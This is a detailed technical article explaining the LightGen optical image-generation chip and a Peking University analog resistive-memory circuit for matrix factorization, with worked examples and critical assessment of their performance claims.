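Here *n*ₕᵢ and *n*ₗₒ are the highest and lowest refractive indices across the channel. A refractive index measures how much a material slows light. One of their channels, 2.2 micrometres wide, carries five modes of infrared light. A single-mode fiber's core is so narrow that it carries only one mode, a round spot that is brightest in the middle.

Whatever pattern arrives at the end of such a fiber, only the part that matches this spot travels on. An overlap integral gives the size of the matching part:

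*c* = ∬ *E*ᵢₙ(*x*, *y*) · *E*\*(*x*, *y*) d*x* d*y*, η = |*c*|²

*E*ᵢₙ is the incoming wave across the end of the fiber, *E* is the fiber's own mode, and the asterisk reverses the sign of the mode's delays. If both waves have a total power of 1, η is the share of the light that enters the fiber. *c* gives the height and delay of the wave inside the fiber.

A fiber end with only two points shows why this compresses. In this example, the fiber's mode has a height of 1/√2 at both points. An incoming wave of the same shape gives *c* = 1, and all its light enters. If the wave is 1/√2 at one point and −1/√2 at the other, the two contributions cancel and no light enters. A wave that falls entirely on either point gives *c* = 1/√2, so half its light enters. The light leaving the fiber is the same in both cases and doesn't show which point was lit, because the fiber has turned two numbers into one.

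LightGen has 100 fibers, so it reduces a picture that may have 262,144 pixels to 100 heights and 100 delays. Stable Diffusion, a widely used digital image generator released in 2022, compresses a picture of the same size into 16,384 numbers. Zhao and colleagues point out that a processor loses information when it has fewer channels than the data have dimensions, so no training could make 100 fibers transmit arbitrary pictures accurately. The loss matters less when the pictures closely resemble one another, because the fibers then have to convey only the differences.

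To find out what information the fibers carried, the LightGen team fed in pictures of dogs and compared the resulting sets of 100 spots using t-SNE, which plots long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, with similar lists close together. Dogs with the same coat colour formed clusters, although the training had used no colour labels. Lightelligence takes this as evidence that the latent space captures fine-grained features, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University describes the chip as enabling light to "understand" meaning. But coat colour is an easy case. A dark dog reflects less light than a pale one over much of the picture, so simple weighted sums of pixel values can pick up the difference without encoding what a dog is.

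### Training on a computer before etching

Earlier optical networks learned from pairs of inputs and correct outputs. A generator has no single correct output, since any convincing new dog will do. The LightGen team therefore developed a training method called BOGT, short for Bayes-based algorithm for Optical Generative model Training. It minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

*L* = α · *l*ₖₗ + β · *l*ₘₛₑ + γ · *l*ₒₚ

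The first two terms come from the digital variational autoencoder. *Machine-learning-assisted photonic device development* writes the digital version as

*D*ₖₗ(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *q*(*z*)) − E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)],

where *x* is an image and *z* its list in the latent space. The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's range for an image, *q*(*z*|*x*), lies from the common curve *q*(*z*). For a range with centre μ and spread σ, compared with a bell curve of centre 0 and spread 1, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A range that matches the curve costs nothing, while one centred on 2 with a spread of 0.5 costs about 2.3. Without this term, the encoder could scatter its images over distant, narrow ranges, and fresh draws from the curve would land in the gaps between them.

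The second part penalizes poor reconstructions, which BOGT measures by the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the pixels of two images. The two parts conflict because wide, overlapping ranges make similar images harder to tell apart. A digital variant called the β-VAE puts extra weight on the divergence so that each number in the list tends to control one recognizable feature. Lightelligence reports that LightGen's latent space performed about as well as those of the ordinary digital version and the β-VAE.

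The third term, *l*ₒₚ, relates to the optics. In diffractive networks, such terms usually favour designs that direct more of the light to the detector, since a design may be accurate in theory but too dim to use.

Zhang presents LightGen's ability to learn without labelled data as an advance. It is one for optical chips, though digital image generators have learned from unlabelled pictures for more than a decade.

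The random draw also has to be done physically. In the 2023 forerunner, the randomness came from noise that the light picked up during transmission. In LightGen, it comes from the coupling into the fibers, which is so sensitive to the shape of the incoming wave that the spots fluctuate slightly.

Like ACCEL, LightGen is trained entirely in a computer model, but LightGen's model also calculates how much light enters each fiber. The team then rounds each delay to one of eight values and etches the result into glass. The rounding changes the fine structure of the layers but makes almost no visible difference to the pictures.

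Misalignment matters more. The team shifted layers by up to half the width of a square and measured the damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how closely two pictures agree. For brightness on a scale from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error),

in decibels, so higher is better. Retraining the later layers raised the PSNR from 13.80 to 16.05 decibels, close to its value without the shift. These figures correspond to typical pixel errors of about 20% and 16% of the full brightness range. LightGen has no rewritable circuit like ACCEL's, so a correction of this kind has to come before the team etches the later layers.

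### Why many layers of glass amount to one

The objection that Wei and colleagues raised against the first diffractive networks, that stacked plates do the work of a single layer, applies to LightGen too. A small example shows why. Let the first layer turn the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ into

*y*₁ = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₂,

and let the second layer turn those into

*v*₁ = *y*₁ and *v*₂ = 3*y*₁ + *y*₂.

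Substituting the first pair into the second gives

*v*₁ = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ and *v*₂ = 3*x*₁ + 7*x*₂.

Written as matrices, with a semicolon between rows, the two layers are *A* = (1, 2; 0, 1) and *B* = (1, 0; 3, 1), and their product is *BA* = (1, 2; 3, 7). If both inputs are 1, the first layer gives 3 and 1, and the second turns those into 3 and 10. Multiplying the inputs by *BA* gives the same result in one step. Adding more layers of this kind would change the numbers in the matrix, but a single matrix multiplication would still be enough.

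If the first layer's outputs are squared before they reach the next layer, the same inputs produce 9 and 28. Doubling both inputs then quadruples the outputs, to 36 and 112. No matrix can do that, because doubling a matrix's inputs always doubles its outputs.

The fibers in the middle of LightGen do not break the chain. The square in the formula for η might suggest a nonlinear step, but η only describes how much power gets in. The wave that travels on is *c*, and *c* doubles when the incoming wave doubles. The whole path from the SLM to the camera is therefore

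**u** = *D* · *F* · *E* · **x**,

where **x** is the wave leaving the SLM, *E* is the matrix of the encoder, *F* that of the fibers, *D* that of the generator, and **u** the wave at the camera. All three matrices are fixed once the glass is etched and the parts are in place.

A useful way to read this formula is to ask what would reach the camera if only one fiber were lit. Fiber number *m* on its own would project a fixed wave pattern *g*ₘ. With all 100 fibers lit, the wave at the camera is

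**u** = *z*₁*g*₁ + *z*₂*g*₂ + … + *z*₁₀₀*g*₁₀₀,

where *z*ₘ is the height and delay of the light in fiber *m*. Every picture that a given generator produces is thus a mixture of the same 100 wave patterns. Extra layers of glass allow better patterns, but their number stays at 100.

### What the camera adds

The camera supplies the missing nonlinearity by squaring the wave, as ACCEL's photodiodes do. Consider one pixel and two fibers, and suppose the generator gives the two a weight of +1 and −1 at that pixel:

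| First fiber | Second fiber | Wave at the pixel | Recorded brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pixel lights up when exactly one of the fibers is lit. A purely linear network cannot compute this function, called exclusive or.

In a full picture, squaring the sum of 100 waves produces one term for each wave and two for each of the 4,950 pairs, because the brightness depends on both the waves' heights and their relative delays. That makes 10,000 fixed brightness patterns, although the 100 spots cannot set the patterns' strengths independently. Two waves that cross at an angle form stripes on the camera, and delaying one wave slides the stripes sideways. Changing the spots can therefore move a feature as well as fade it in or out.

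Even so, this squaring is LightGen's only nonlinear step, and it comes at the end, with no weights after it like those in ACCEL's circuit. A digital image generator has dozens of nonlinear steps, so early layers can set an animal's pose and later ones can draw fur that fits the pose. To add a second step, LightGen would have to send the camera's recording back to an SLM and through more glass, and it would no longer be all-optical.

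An SLM can add some nonlinearity at the start if it displays the data as delays rather than brightness, because the wave then depends on the data through a sine and a cosine. Zhao and colleagues use this effect in their tiny processors, which receive data as delays and output answers as brightness, and they call the result "slightly nonlinear". Their smallest device sorted iris flowers into three species with 86.7% accuracy in an experiment and 100% in simulation.

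Other optical generators and image processors are less purely optical than LightGen so that they can include more nonlinear steps. In *Optical generative models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), use a small digital network to turn random noise into a pattern of delays, which optics then turn into a picture. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in August 2025, four months before LightGen's. *Compressing and expanding optical matrix-vector multipliers for enabling optical image encoder-decoders* describes an autoencoder that compresses 28 × 28-pixel images into 18 numbers and applies its nonlinear function electronically. In *All Optical Nonlinear Diffractive Deep Network for Ultrafast Image Denoising*, Zhou (2025) proposes nonlinear layers within the optical stack.

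In *Photonic computing chips under the speed-complexity trade-off*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that complex tasks need powerful nonlinear operations, programmability and low noise, all of which remain hard to achieve with optics alone. Adding electronics would help with these tasks but take more time and power. Three of the article's four authors also co-wrote the LightGen paper.

### Animal faces at 512 × 512 pixels

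The animal pictures are LightGen's best-known result. They show animals of various kinds, colours and expressions in different surroundings, and Lightelligence points to the texture of the fur and the reflections in the eyes. The real photographs used for comparison come from Animal Faces-HQ, a public set of about 15,000 close-ups of cats, dogs and wild animals.

This collection suits an optical generator well because each photograph shows one animal face, cropped so that the eyes are near the centre. Researchers found in the late 1980s that mixtures of a few dozen fixed patterns reproduce human faces quite well if the faces are aligned like this. Aligned animal faces should be similarly easier to reproduce with a set of 100 wave patterns. Street scenes would be much harder, because a car or a person may appear anywhere and at any size.

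The 100 spots cannot specify individual hairs, so most of the fine texture must come from the patterns etched into the generator. Producing sharp texture in a physical device is still an achievement, because dust, stray light and etching errors all tend to blur it.

The team assessed these pictures with a digital image classifier, which recognized the generated animals about as accurately as real ones from the test data. This shows that the generated cats have the features a network uses to identify cats, but not that the pictures are varied or new. A generator that produced the same excellent cat every time, or reproduced its training photographs, would also score well. The Fréchet inception distance, a common measure in digital work, compares the statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of a set of real ones, and it gets worse when variety is missing. Lightelligence cites only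 classification accuracy for the animals.

### Removing noise and changing style

LightGen's fibers filter out noise because they accept only 100 of the patterns that a beam can contain, while random noise spreads over all of them. If the noise were spread evenly over 10,000 patterns, 99% of its power would stay outside the fibers. Training shapes the encoder so that most of the useful signal gets in. In the experiments, LightGen recovered legible cursive handwriting from heavily corrupted images.

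The same filter limits what LightGen can clean. A generator trained on handwriting can only draw things that resemble handwriting, so it would turn an unfamiliar picture into the nearest mixture of strokes it has learned. This helps with damaged characters, whose missing parts are predictable, but in a medical scan it might remove an unusual detail that a doctor needs to see.

For style transfer, LightGen redraws a simple picture, such as a sketch of an apple, in the style of Van Gogh, the abstract painter Kazimir Malevich or a mosaic. All the styles share one encoder, but each has its own generator in a separate region of the glass. Choosing a style means steering the light to the right region. Users can choose only styles for which the team has already etched a generator.

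LightGen processes each image whole, whereas many earlier optical chips had too few inputs and had to cut the image into small blocks. In the style experiments, the block method left broken strokes where the blocks met, while LightGen kept long curves intact. This is an advantage over other optical chips but not over digital generators, which can also process an image of this size in one piece.

Lightelligence rates the results as comparable, both by eye and by numerical measures, to those of three digital systems: VGG-19, StyleGAN and StyleID. VGG-19 is an image-recognition network from 2014 that early style-transfer programs used to compare textures. StyleGAN is an image generator that Nvidia introduced in 2018, and StyleID is a more recent method built on Stable Diffusion. Style has no correct answer, so a numerical score for it depends heavily on the measure chosen, and Lightelligence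 does not name the measures it used.

### Furniture from new angles

In the 3D experiments, LightGen produced views of furniture in an indoor scene at 256 × 256 pixels, a quarter as many pixels as in the animal pictures. It learned from 2D views of the objects, without 3D models. Changing the SLM's input alters the spots in the fibers, which changes the angle from which a chair appears or details such as its armrests. The output is always a 2D picture, so "3D generation" here means producing consistent views of an object rather than its 3D shape.

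Sun and colleagues also list high-resolution video among LightGen's results. A generator of this type can make video by changing the spots slightly from one frame to the next.

On the furniture, LightGen is compared with NeRF (neural radiance field), a digital method from 2020. A NeRF learns a single scene from many photographs taken at known positions. To draw a new view, it follows a line of sight through the scene for every pixel and calculates the colour and density at many points along it. This takes a lot of computation, but it lets the camera move freely. LightGen turns the spots directly into a finished picture, without calculating where anything is in space.

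Lightelligence reports a PSNR comparable to NeRF's. PSNR is a stricter test than classification accuracy because it compares the picture with a correct view pixel by pixel, but blur can raise the score. Suppose a row of four pixels should read 0, 0, 1, 1. A sharp edge in slightly the wrong place, 0, 0, 0, 1, has a mean squared error of 0.25 and a PSNR of 6 decibels. A smear from dark to light, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, scores 12.6 decibels, although most people would prefer the sharp edge. Images with similar PSNRs can therefore differ visibly in sharpness.

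### How far "comparable" goes

LightGen's speed claims depend largely on the comparison of image quality, because a chip that makes worse pictures could be faster for that reason alone. Zhang quotes the *Science* paper as describing quality "comparable with that of real-world electronic AI models". Lightelligence limits the claim to comparable performance in specific tasks, which fits the evidence better.

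Some of the digital systems are much fairer comparisons for LightGen than others. A NeRF represents only one scene, so LightGen's furniture generator is, if anything, more general. A StyleGAN network usually learns one kind of picture, such as human faces or cars, much as a LightGen generator does. Stable Diffusion is a poor match because it can generate images of almost any subject from a written description. Its first version has roughly a billion weights, about 500 times the number of delays in LightGen, and a test on animal faces uses only a small part of what those weights can do. A small digital generator trained only on animal faces would be a closer match, and it too would need far less computation than Stable Diffusion.

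Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, so it starts from random noise and removes it in repeated steps. Many current generative models need hundreds to thousands of such steps, according to UCLA Samueli's *Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), although faster versions need only a few. LightGen produces an image in one pass of light. Part of that saving comes from the choice of model, since a digital variational autoencoder also needs only one pass.

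LightGen takes an image as input, and none of its demonstrated tasks starts from text. To handle a request for two dogs on a red sofa, it would need a language model to interpret the request and a generator that can arrange several objects in one scene. Current image generators do this routinely and let users correct the result in words. Adding even one new subject to LightGen, such as ships instead of animals, would require training another generator on a computer and etching it into new glass.

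## Peking University's analog chip: factorizing matrices in resistive memory

The Peking University chip performs non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) rather than running a neural network. NMF approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries. Recommendation services use such factorizations to predict how someone would rate a film. Zhong Sun's group, which also built the high-precision equation solver of October 2025, described the chip in *Nature Communications*.

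### Predicting a rating from two small tables

Suppose three people have rated films from 1 to 5, and Ben has not seen the space film:

| | Heist film | Space film | Romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | – | 4 |
| Cara | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Two numbers per person and two per film reproduce every rating in the table. Ana gets (2, 1), Ben (1, 2) and Cara (1, 1), while the heist film gets (2, 0), the space film (2, 1) and the romance (0, 2). The predicted rating is the product of the person's and the film's first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For Ana and the space film this gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as in the table. For Ben it gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the space film would be a reasonable recommendation.

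The two numbers measure features that look like "action" and "romance" in this example. The algorithm has no such labels and finds whatever features fit the ratings best. *Recovering Individual Emotional States from Sparse Ratings Using Collaborative Filtering* calls these features latent factors and describes each person's numbers as weights on these factors.

In a table this small, the features take up more room than the ratings, but in larger tables they take up less. MovieLens 100k, a public dataset often used to test recommendation methods, covers 943 people and 1,682 films. A full table would have about 1.6 million entries, while two features per person and per film come to 5,250 numbers.

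Let *R* be the table of ratings, *U* the table of people's features and *V* the table of films' features. If *R* has no gaps, the factorization should minimize the total squared error,

*J* = Σᵢ Σⱼ (*r*ᵢⱼ − Σₖ *u*ᵢₖ*v*ⱼₖ)²,

with every *u* and *v* at least zero. The inner sum is the predicted rating of film *j* by person *i*.

MovieLens 100k contains 100,000 ratings, so about 94% of its table is empty. Treating the gaps as zeros would amount to assuming that people hate every film they haven't seen. The sum should therefore cover only Ω, the set of entries that have a rating:

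*J* = Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈Ω (*r*ᵢⱼ − Σₖ *u*ᵢₖ*v*ⱼₖ)² + λ(Σ *u*ᵢₖ² + Σ *v*ⱼₖ²).

The second part, called regularization, penalizes large feature values. Without it, a film with a single very high rating could get extreme features that give absurd predictions for everyone else. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

NMF's ban on negative numbers suits data such as brightness, which cannot fall below zero, and makes the features easier to interpret because they can only add to one another. It also suits resistive memory, because one cell can store one number without the paired wires that negative weights require. *Gradient Decomposition Methods for Training Neural Networks With Non-ideal Synaptic Devices* points out that other factorizations can produce negative terms even from purely positive data.

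### Solving for one table at a time

Borle, Nicholas and colleagues (2025) note in *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Using Non-Von Neumann Computers* that the general problem of finding the best pair of tables is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. The problem becomes much easier if one table is already known. With the people's features fixed, finding each film's features is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to scattered points.

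Alternating least squares starts with a guess for *U* and solves for *V*. Then it fixes *V*, solves for a better *U*, and repeats.

Take a table with the rows (2, 4) and (3, 6), and use one feature. Let the first guess for the two people be *u* = (1, 1). With one feature, the least-squares value for a film is the sum of each rating times that person's feature, divided by the sum of the squared features:

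- first film = (1 × 2 + 1 × 3) ÷ (1² + 1²) = 2.5
- second film = (1 × 4 + 1 × 6) ÷ (1² + 1²) = 5

So *v* = (2.5, 5). Both people now have the same predictions, 2.5 and 5, and the total squared error is 2.5. The second half of the cycle fixes *v* and solves for the people:

- first person = (2.5 × 2 + 5 × 4) ÷ (2.5² + 5²) = 25 ÷ 31.25 = 0.8
- second person = (2.5 × 3 + 5 × 6) ÷ 31.25 = 37.5 ÷ 31.25 = 1.2

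The products of (0.8, 1.2) and (2.5, 5) are exactly 2, 4, 3 and 6, so one cycle is enough. This table is unusually simple because its second column is twice its first.

If the 6 is missing, the method leaves it out of both sums. The second film then has only one rating, and its feature comes to 4 instead of 5. The prediction for the missing rating is 4.8 after one cycle, 5.4 after two and 5.7 after three. It approaches 6, the only value that fits the pattern of the other three ratings.

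Each exact half-cycle either reduces the error or leaves it unchanged. The method may stop at a solution that is not the best overall, in which case starting from a different guess may give a better result.

With several features, the least-squares answer for one film has to satisfy

*U*ᵀ(*U***v** − **r**) = 0,

where **r** holds the film's ratings and **v** its features. *U***v** is the list of predictions, so *U***v** − **r** is the list of errors. The matrix *U*ᵀ, which is *U* with its rows and columns swapped, adds up these errors once for each feature, weighting every person's error by that person's value for the feature. At the best fit all these sums are zero, since otherwise a small change in **v** would reduce the total. A digital computer solves the equation by calculating **v** = (*U*ᵀ*U*)⁻¹*U*ᵀ**r**. The analog chip solves it by letting voltages settle.

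### An earlier circuit with two arrays

Sun had already built a least-squares circuit at the Politecnico di Milano, described in *One-step regression and classification with crosspoint resistive memory arrays* (Sun, Pedretti and colleagues, 2020). The circuit stored the same matrix in two crossbar arrays connected in a loop. The first array multiplied the matrix by a trial answer **v**, and input currents subtracted the data. One amplifier per row converted the resulting error to a voltage, and the second array multiplied these voltages by the transposed matrix. A second set of amplifiers, one for each unknown, adjusted **v** until the currents from the second array fell to zero.

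The team tested the circuit by fitting a straight line to six points. The line's intercept came out 4.86% too low and its slope 0.82% too high.

This design needs one amplifier for every row of data and one for every unknown, or *q* + *p* amplifiers for a matrix with *q* rows and *p* columns. In a simulation with 333 house prices and 14 unknowns, that means 347 amplifiers. An amplifier takes up far more space than a memory cell and draws power whenever the circuit is on.

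### One array and fewer amplifiers

The NMF chip removes the row amplifiers by putting both copies of *U* side by side in one array. *In-memory analog solution of compressed sensing recovery in one step* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) had introduced this arrangement for a different task, reconstructing a signal from a small number of measurements.

For a matrix with *q* rows and *p* columns, the array has *q* rows and 2*p* + 1 columns of cells. The first copy of *U* receives the trial answer as voltages. The columns of the second copy connect to the inputs of *p* amplifiers, whose outputs supply the voltages for the first copy, closing the loop. The extra column is grounded and holds a compensation cell for each row.

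In an ordinary crossbar, amplifiers hold the output wires at zero volts. Here the row wires have no amplifiers, so each takes whatever voltage balances the currents flowing into and out of it. The first copy pushes in a current for the prediction, and the input draws out a current for the actual rating *r*ᵢ. The difference leaves through the row's cells and raises or lowers the row's voltage to

*V*ᵢ = (Σₖ *u*ᵢₖ*v*ₖ − *r*ᵢ) / *c*,

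where *c* is the total conductance of all the cells in the row. The voltage on each row wire is therefore that row's error, divided by a constant. These voltages drive currents through the second copy of *U*, and each column there adds up the errors weighted by one feature. This is the product *U*ᵀ(*U***v** − **r**), apart from the factor 1/*c*.

An amplifier's input draws almost no current. If the sum of the errors in its column is positive, its output falls, which lowers the predictions; if the sum is negative, its output rises. The voltages stop changing when every column's sum is zero, and **v** is then the least-squares answer.

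The first half-cycle from the earlier example shows this. The array stores *u* = (1, 1) twice, so each row has a total conductance of 2. The input is the first film's ratings, 2 and 3. If the amplifier's output starts at 1, the row voltages are (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 and (1 − 3)/2 = −1. Their sum is negative, so the output rises. When it reaches 2.5, the row voltages are +0.25 and −0.25. These cancel, so the output stays at 2.5, which matches the arithmetic.

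The compensation column matters when the rows have different totals. The second half-cycle stores 2.5 in one row and 5 in the other. Two copies give totals of 5 and 10, so the first row needs a compensation cell of 5 to reach 10. Without that cell, the same error would produce twice as much voltage in the first row as in the second, and the circuit would give the first row too much weight. For a person whose ratings are 2 and 5, the answer would be 0.933 instead of 0.96. Calculating the compensation values only requires adding up each row before writing the cells.

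The number of amplifiers falls from *q* + *p* to *p*, so the house-price problem would need 14 instead of 347. The reduction grows with the number of rows, which in NMF is the number of people or films, while *p*, the number of features, usually stays small.

### Keeping answers positive and leaving out gaps

Ordinary least squares can give negative answers even when all the data are positive. Suppose the two rows of *U* are (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the ratings are 3 and 2. The exact solution is **v** = (4, −1). Replacing −1 with zero afterwards makes both predictions 4, with a squared error of 5. If the second value is instead fixed at zero from the start, the best first value is 2.5, with a squared error of only 0.5.

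The circuit applies this constraint while it settles. Its amplifiers have a single power supply, running from zero to a positive voltage, so their outputs cannot go below zero. In the example, the second amplifier gets stuck at zero while the first keeps adjusting to near 2.5. Wang and colleagues had suppressed negative outputs in the same way.

Regularization takes one more component per amplifier, a conductance *g* from its output back to its input. This adds a current proportional to the answer itself, so the balance becomes

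*U*ᵀ(*U***v** − **r**)/*c* + *g***v** = 0, or **v** = (*U*ᵀ*U* + *cg* **I**)⁻¹*U*ᵀ**r**,

where **I** is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product *cg* plays the part of λ in the cost function. With *u* = (1, 1), ratings of 2 and 3 and a penalty of 0.5, the answer drops from 2.5 to 2. *Realizing Ultra-Fast and Energy-Efficient Baseband Processing Using Analogue Resistive Switching Memory* (2022) derives the same relation for a two-array circuit intended for wireless networks. Disconnecting the feedback conductance there restores plain least squares.

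To handle a missing rating, the circuit needs only a switch that connects the rating's row wire to ground. The row's voltage is then zero whatever the prediction is, so the row adds nothing to any column and the amplifiers settle as if that person were not in the table. Missing ratings also make regularization more important. If a film has one rating but two features, infinitely many pairs of values fit that rating perfectly, and the regularization penalty selects the smallest pair.

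### What "one step" covers

Sun co-wrote the part on in-memory computing in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), an overview that describes the circuit as solving each least-squares problem in one step, which is the time the voltages take to settle. A complete factorization still takes many steps, because the circuit handles one column of the table at a time and the algorithm alternates between *U* and *V*.

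The new matrix has to be written into the array between half-cycles, and writing resistive memory is slow compared with reading it. Wang and colleagues programmed each cell repeatedly, checking its conductance after every attempt, until it was within 5% of the target. *Memristive Linear Algebra* (2024) objects to "one-step" claims for matrix inversion for a similar reason: just storing an *N* × *N* matrix takes on the order of *N*² operations, so the total cannot be constant.

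How much this matters depends on how often the circuit uses a matrix before replacing it. The circuit can use one stored table of people's features for all 1,682 films in MovieLens, one after another. A small piece of an image may have only a few columns, so writing takes up a much larger share of the work. Frequent rewriting also wears out the cells. Running ten full cycles on each of 3,750 pieces, with two writes per cycle, would write each cell 75,000 times, half the 150,000 writes for which Wang and colleagues tested their devices.

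### Twenty memory cells on a circuit board

The array in the recommendation experiment had 4 × 5 cells, just enough for two copies of a 4 × 2 matrix and a compensation column. Separate amplifiers and a microcontroller (a small digital processor) surrounded it on circuit boards. At this size, the new design needs two amplifiers instead of six. Because the amplifiers did their part of the computation outside the memory chip, the term "analog chip" overstates how much of the apparatus was on the chip. The speed and energy gains the press reported are projections.

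The set-up resembles the Peking University group's earlier circuit, described in *Pushing compressed sensing to real-time edge applications* (2023). For that circuit, the team made the resistive memory with a standard semiconductor process, then assembled the rest on a printed circuit board with off-the-shelf amplifiers.

Circuits of this family can be built entirely on one piece of silicon. The Chinese company Anatrix has done this for the October 2025 equation solver with its AX100 chip, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). The AX100 solves matrix equations, the central step of NMF, but this does not demonstrate the NMF circuit itself.

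### Compressing a NASA image by half

For the image experiment, the team cut a NASA picture of 200 × 100 pixels into 3,750 patches and factorized them. The two factors together contained half as many numbers as the original. Multiplying the factors produced an image with a PSNR of 32.88 decibels, compared with 34.27 decibels for the same factorization on a digital computer.

A colour picture of this size has 60,000 brightness values, 20,000 each for red, green and blue. Dividing them among 3,750 patches leaves 16 per patch, which would be a square of 4 × 4 pixels in one colour. The compression appears to have worked by approximating each square as a column of four numbers multiplied by a row of four, which takes eight numbers instead of 16.

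The two PSNR values correspond to typical pixel errors of 2.3% and 1.9% of the full brightness range. Nearly three quarters of the chip's squared error therefore comes from the compression method, which would cause it on any computer, and the rest comes from the analog hardware. Few viewers would notice this difference in an ordinary photograph, although it might matter in a scientific measurement.

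The result is better than the 27 decibels that the group's 2023 circuit achieved with images also compressed by half, but the tasks differ. The 2023 circuit reconstructed each patch from a few random mixtures of its pixels, while NMF fits its eight numbers to the full patch.

Compression by half is modest, since a JPEG commonly takes up a tenth of the space of the raw image with little visible damage, and any phone can produce one almost instantly. The experiment is more convincing as a test of the circuit's accuracy than as a new way to store pictures.

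### Recommending films in small blocks

The recommendation experiment used MovieLens 100k, processed in 4 × 2 blocks to fit the array. The analog circuit predicted ratings held back for testing almost as accurately as a digital computer, with an error of 0.0800 compared with 0.0799.

The gap is surprisingly small given the clear loss in the image experiment, probably because the model fits the image much better than it fits people's tastes. Independent errors add as squares, so a small error adds little to a much larger one. In the image, the method's own error was only 1.9% of full brightness, so a further hardware error of about 1.2% raised the total to 2.3%. If a model's predictions of people's tastes are typically wrong by 28%, an extra error of 1.2% raises the total to only 28.03%.

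The close agreement shows that the circuit ran the algorithm accurately enough for this task. Both versions share the algorithm's weaknesses, so their agreement doesn't show that the predictions were good.

### Why errors in the cells do little damage

Alternating least squares can correct for some errors in the stored values. In the earlier table with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6), if the second cell stores 1.1 instead of 1 in both copies, the circuit computes *v* = (2.40, 4.80) instead of (2.5, 5). The next half-cycle fits the people to these values and gives *u* = (0.83, 1.25). The products are again 2, 4, 3 and 6. The error changes the features but not the predictions, because many different pairs of tables have the same product.

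No later step corrects errors made in the last half-cycle. If the cells for the second film store a value 5% too high at that point, the people's features and all the predictions come out about 4% too low. Possible remedies include writing the last table more carefully than the others or running the last half-cycle on a digital processor.

Large tables also help, because random errors in individual cells partly cancel when hundreds of rows contribute to each answer. A four-row array benefits much less. Sun and colleagues simulated their 2020 circuit with cells that could hold only 32 levels and typically missed the intended level by half a step. On the 333 houses used for fitting, the typical price error rose about 0.5%, from $4,732 to $4,756.

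Tolerance for error is limited because, as Ulmann and colleagues warn, small errors in conductance grow when a matrix is ill-conditioned. In NMF, this happens when two features are nearly the same. If everyone who likes action films likes science fiction equally, the ratings give little basis for dividing a film's appeal between the two genres. A slight error in the cells can then shift most of that appeal from one genre to the other. The prediction depends on the sum of the two, which changes much less. Regularization also helps because it discourages large opposing changes.

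Imprecise devices even help some algorithms. *In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations* (2022) describes a system that breaks a combined pattern into components from known lists. Its search can get stuck repeating the same wrong combinations, and random variation in the memory cells helps it escape. Alternating least squares has no such loops because its error never rises in exact arithmetic, so for NMF the variation is a drawback, though the algorithm tolerates it well.

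### What small blocks leave out

A 4 × 4 patch described by one column and one row can reproduce an even surface or a horizontal or vertical edge, but not a diagonal. If the four pixels on the diagonal are white and the rest black, the best approximation either keeps one white pixel and loses the other three or spreads a faint grey over the whole square, with the same squared error. More features per patch would solve this, but two features already take 16 numbers, as many as the patch has pixels, so nothing is compressed. Larger patches can have several features and still save space.

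Each patch also has its own factors, so neighbouring patches aren't constrained to match at their borders. The factorization doesn't use similarities between patches either, although a method that processed the whole image could describe a repeated texture once and reuse it.

Ratings pose a different problem because a film's features should reflect everyone who rated it, but the array has room for only four people at a time. Averaging the answers from separate blocks of people gives the wrong result. Suppose two people in one block each have a feature of 1 and give a rating of 2, so the block's answer is 2. Two people in another block each have a feature of 3 and give a rating of 9, so that block's answer is 3. The average is 2.5, but least squares on all four ratings gives 58 ÷ 20 = 2.9, because people with larger features carry more weight. A controller can combine the blocks correctly,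 but only by doing part of the calculation digitally.

Digital programs also divide large factorizations into parts. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Not too big* (2023) describes an NMF algorithm that splits data into batches when the data exceed a computer's memory. It runs on machines from laptops to the Summit supercomputer. Its batches can be as large as the memory allows, and it combines the results with full digital precision. A 20-cell array, by contrast, has to be reloaded thousands of times for a table that fits easily on a phone.

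The width of the blocks also matters. Two features can separate people who prefer action from people who prefer romance, but they can't also capture people's taste for old films, horror or subtitles. Practical factorization models commonly use dozens or hundreds of features. With 50 features, the array would need 101 columns and 50 amplifiers.

### Comparison with current recommendation systems

An error of 0.0800 is hard to compare with other results because researchers usually report errors in stars. In 2023, Wang and colleagues measured error by dividing the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the squared true values. If the film experiment used the same measure, 0.0800 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.05 stars. Predicting the overall average of 3.5 stars for every rating would give an error of about 1.13 stars, and the best published methods for MovieLens 100k reach roughly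 0.9. Under that assumption, the factorization improves on the constant guess by about a third as much as the best methods do, on both the chip and the digital computer.

Matrix factorization became popular for recommendation during the Netflix Prize, a competition that ran from 2006 to 2009, and it remains a strong baseline for tables of ratings. Large video and shopping services now rely mainly on neural networks that also use what a user has just watched, the time of day and the content of each item. These models can recommend a film that nobody has rated yet, which NMF cannot do because a film without ratings has an empty column and the penalty sets all its features to zero.

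## How the speed and energy figures were calculated

Researchers can measure a chip's time and energy use, but to state its performance in TOPS or TOPS/W they also need an operation count. Light passing through an optical chip doesn't execute a program with countable operations, so the chip's designers have to decide how many operations each pass counts as. For ACCEL, the possible counts range from a few thousand operations per image to more than 50 billion.

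### ACCEL's 72 nanoseconds

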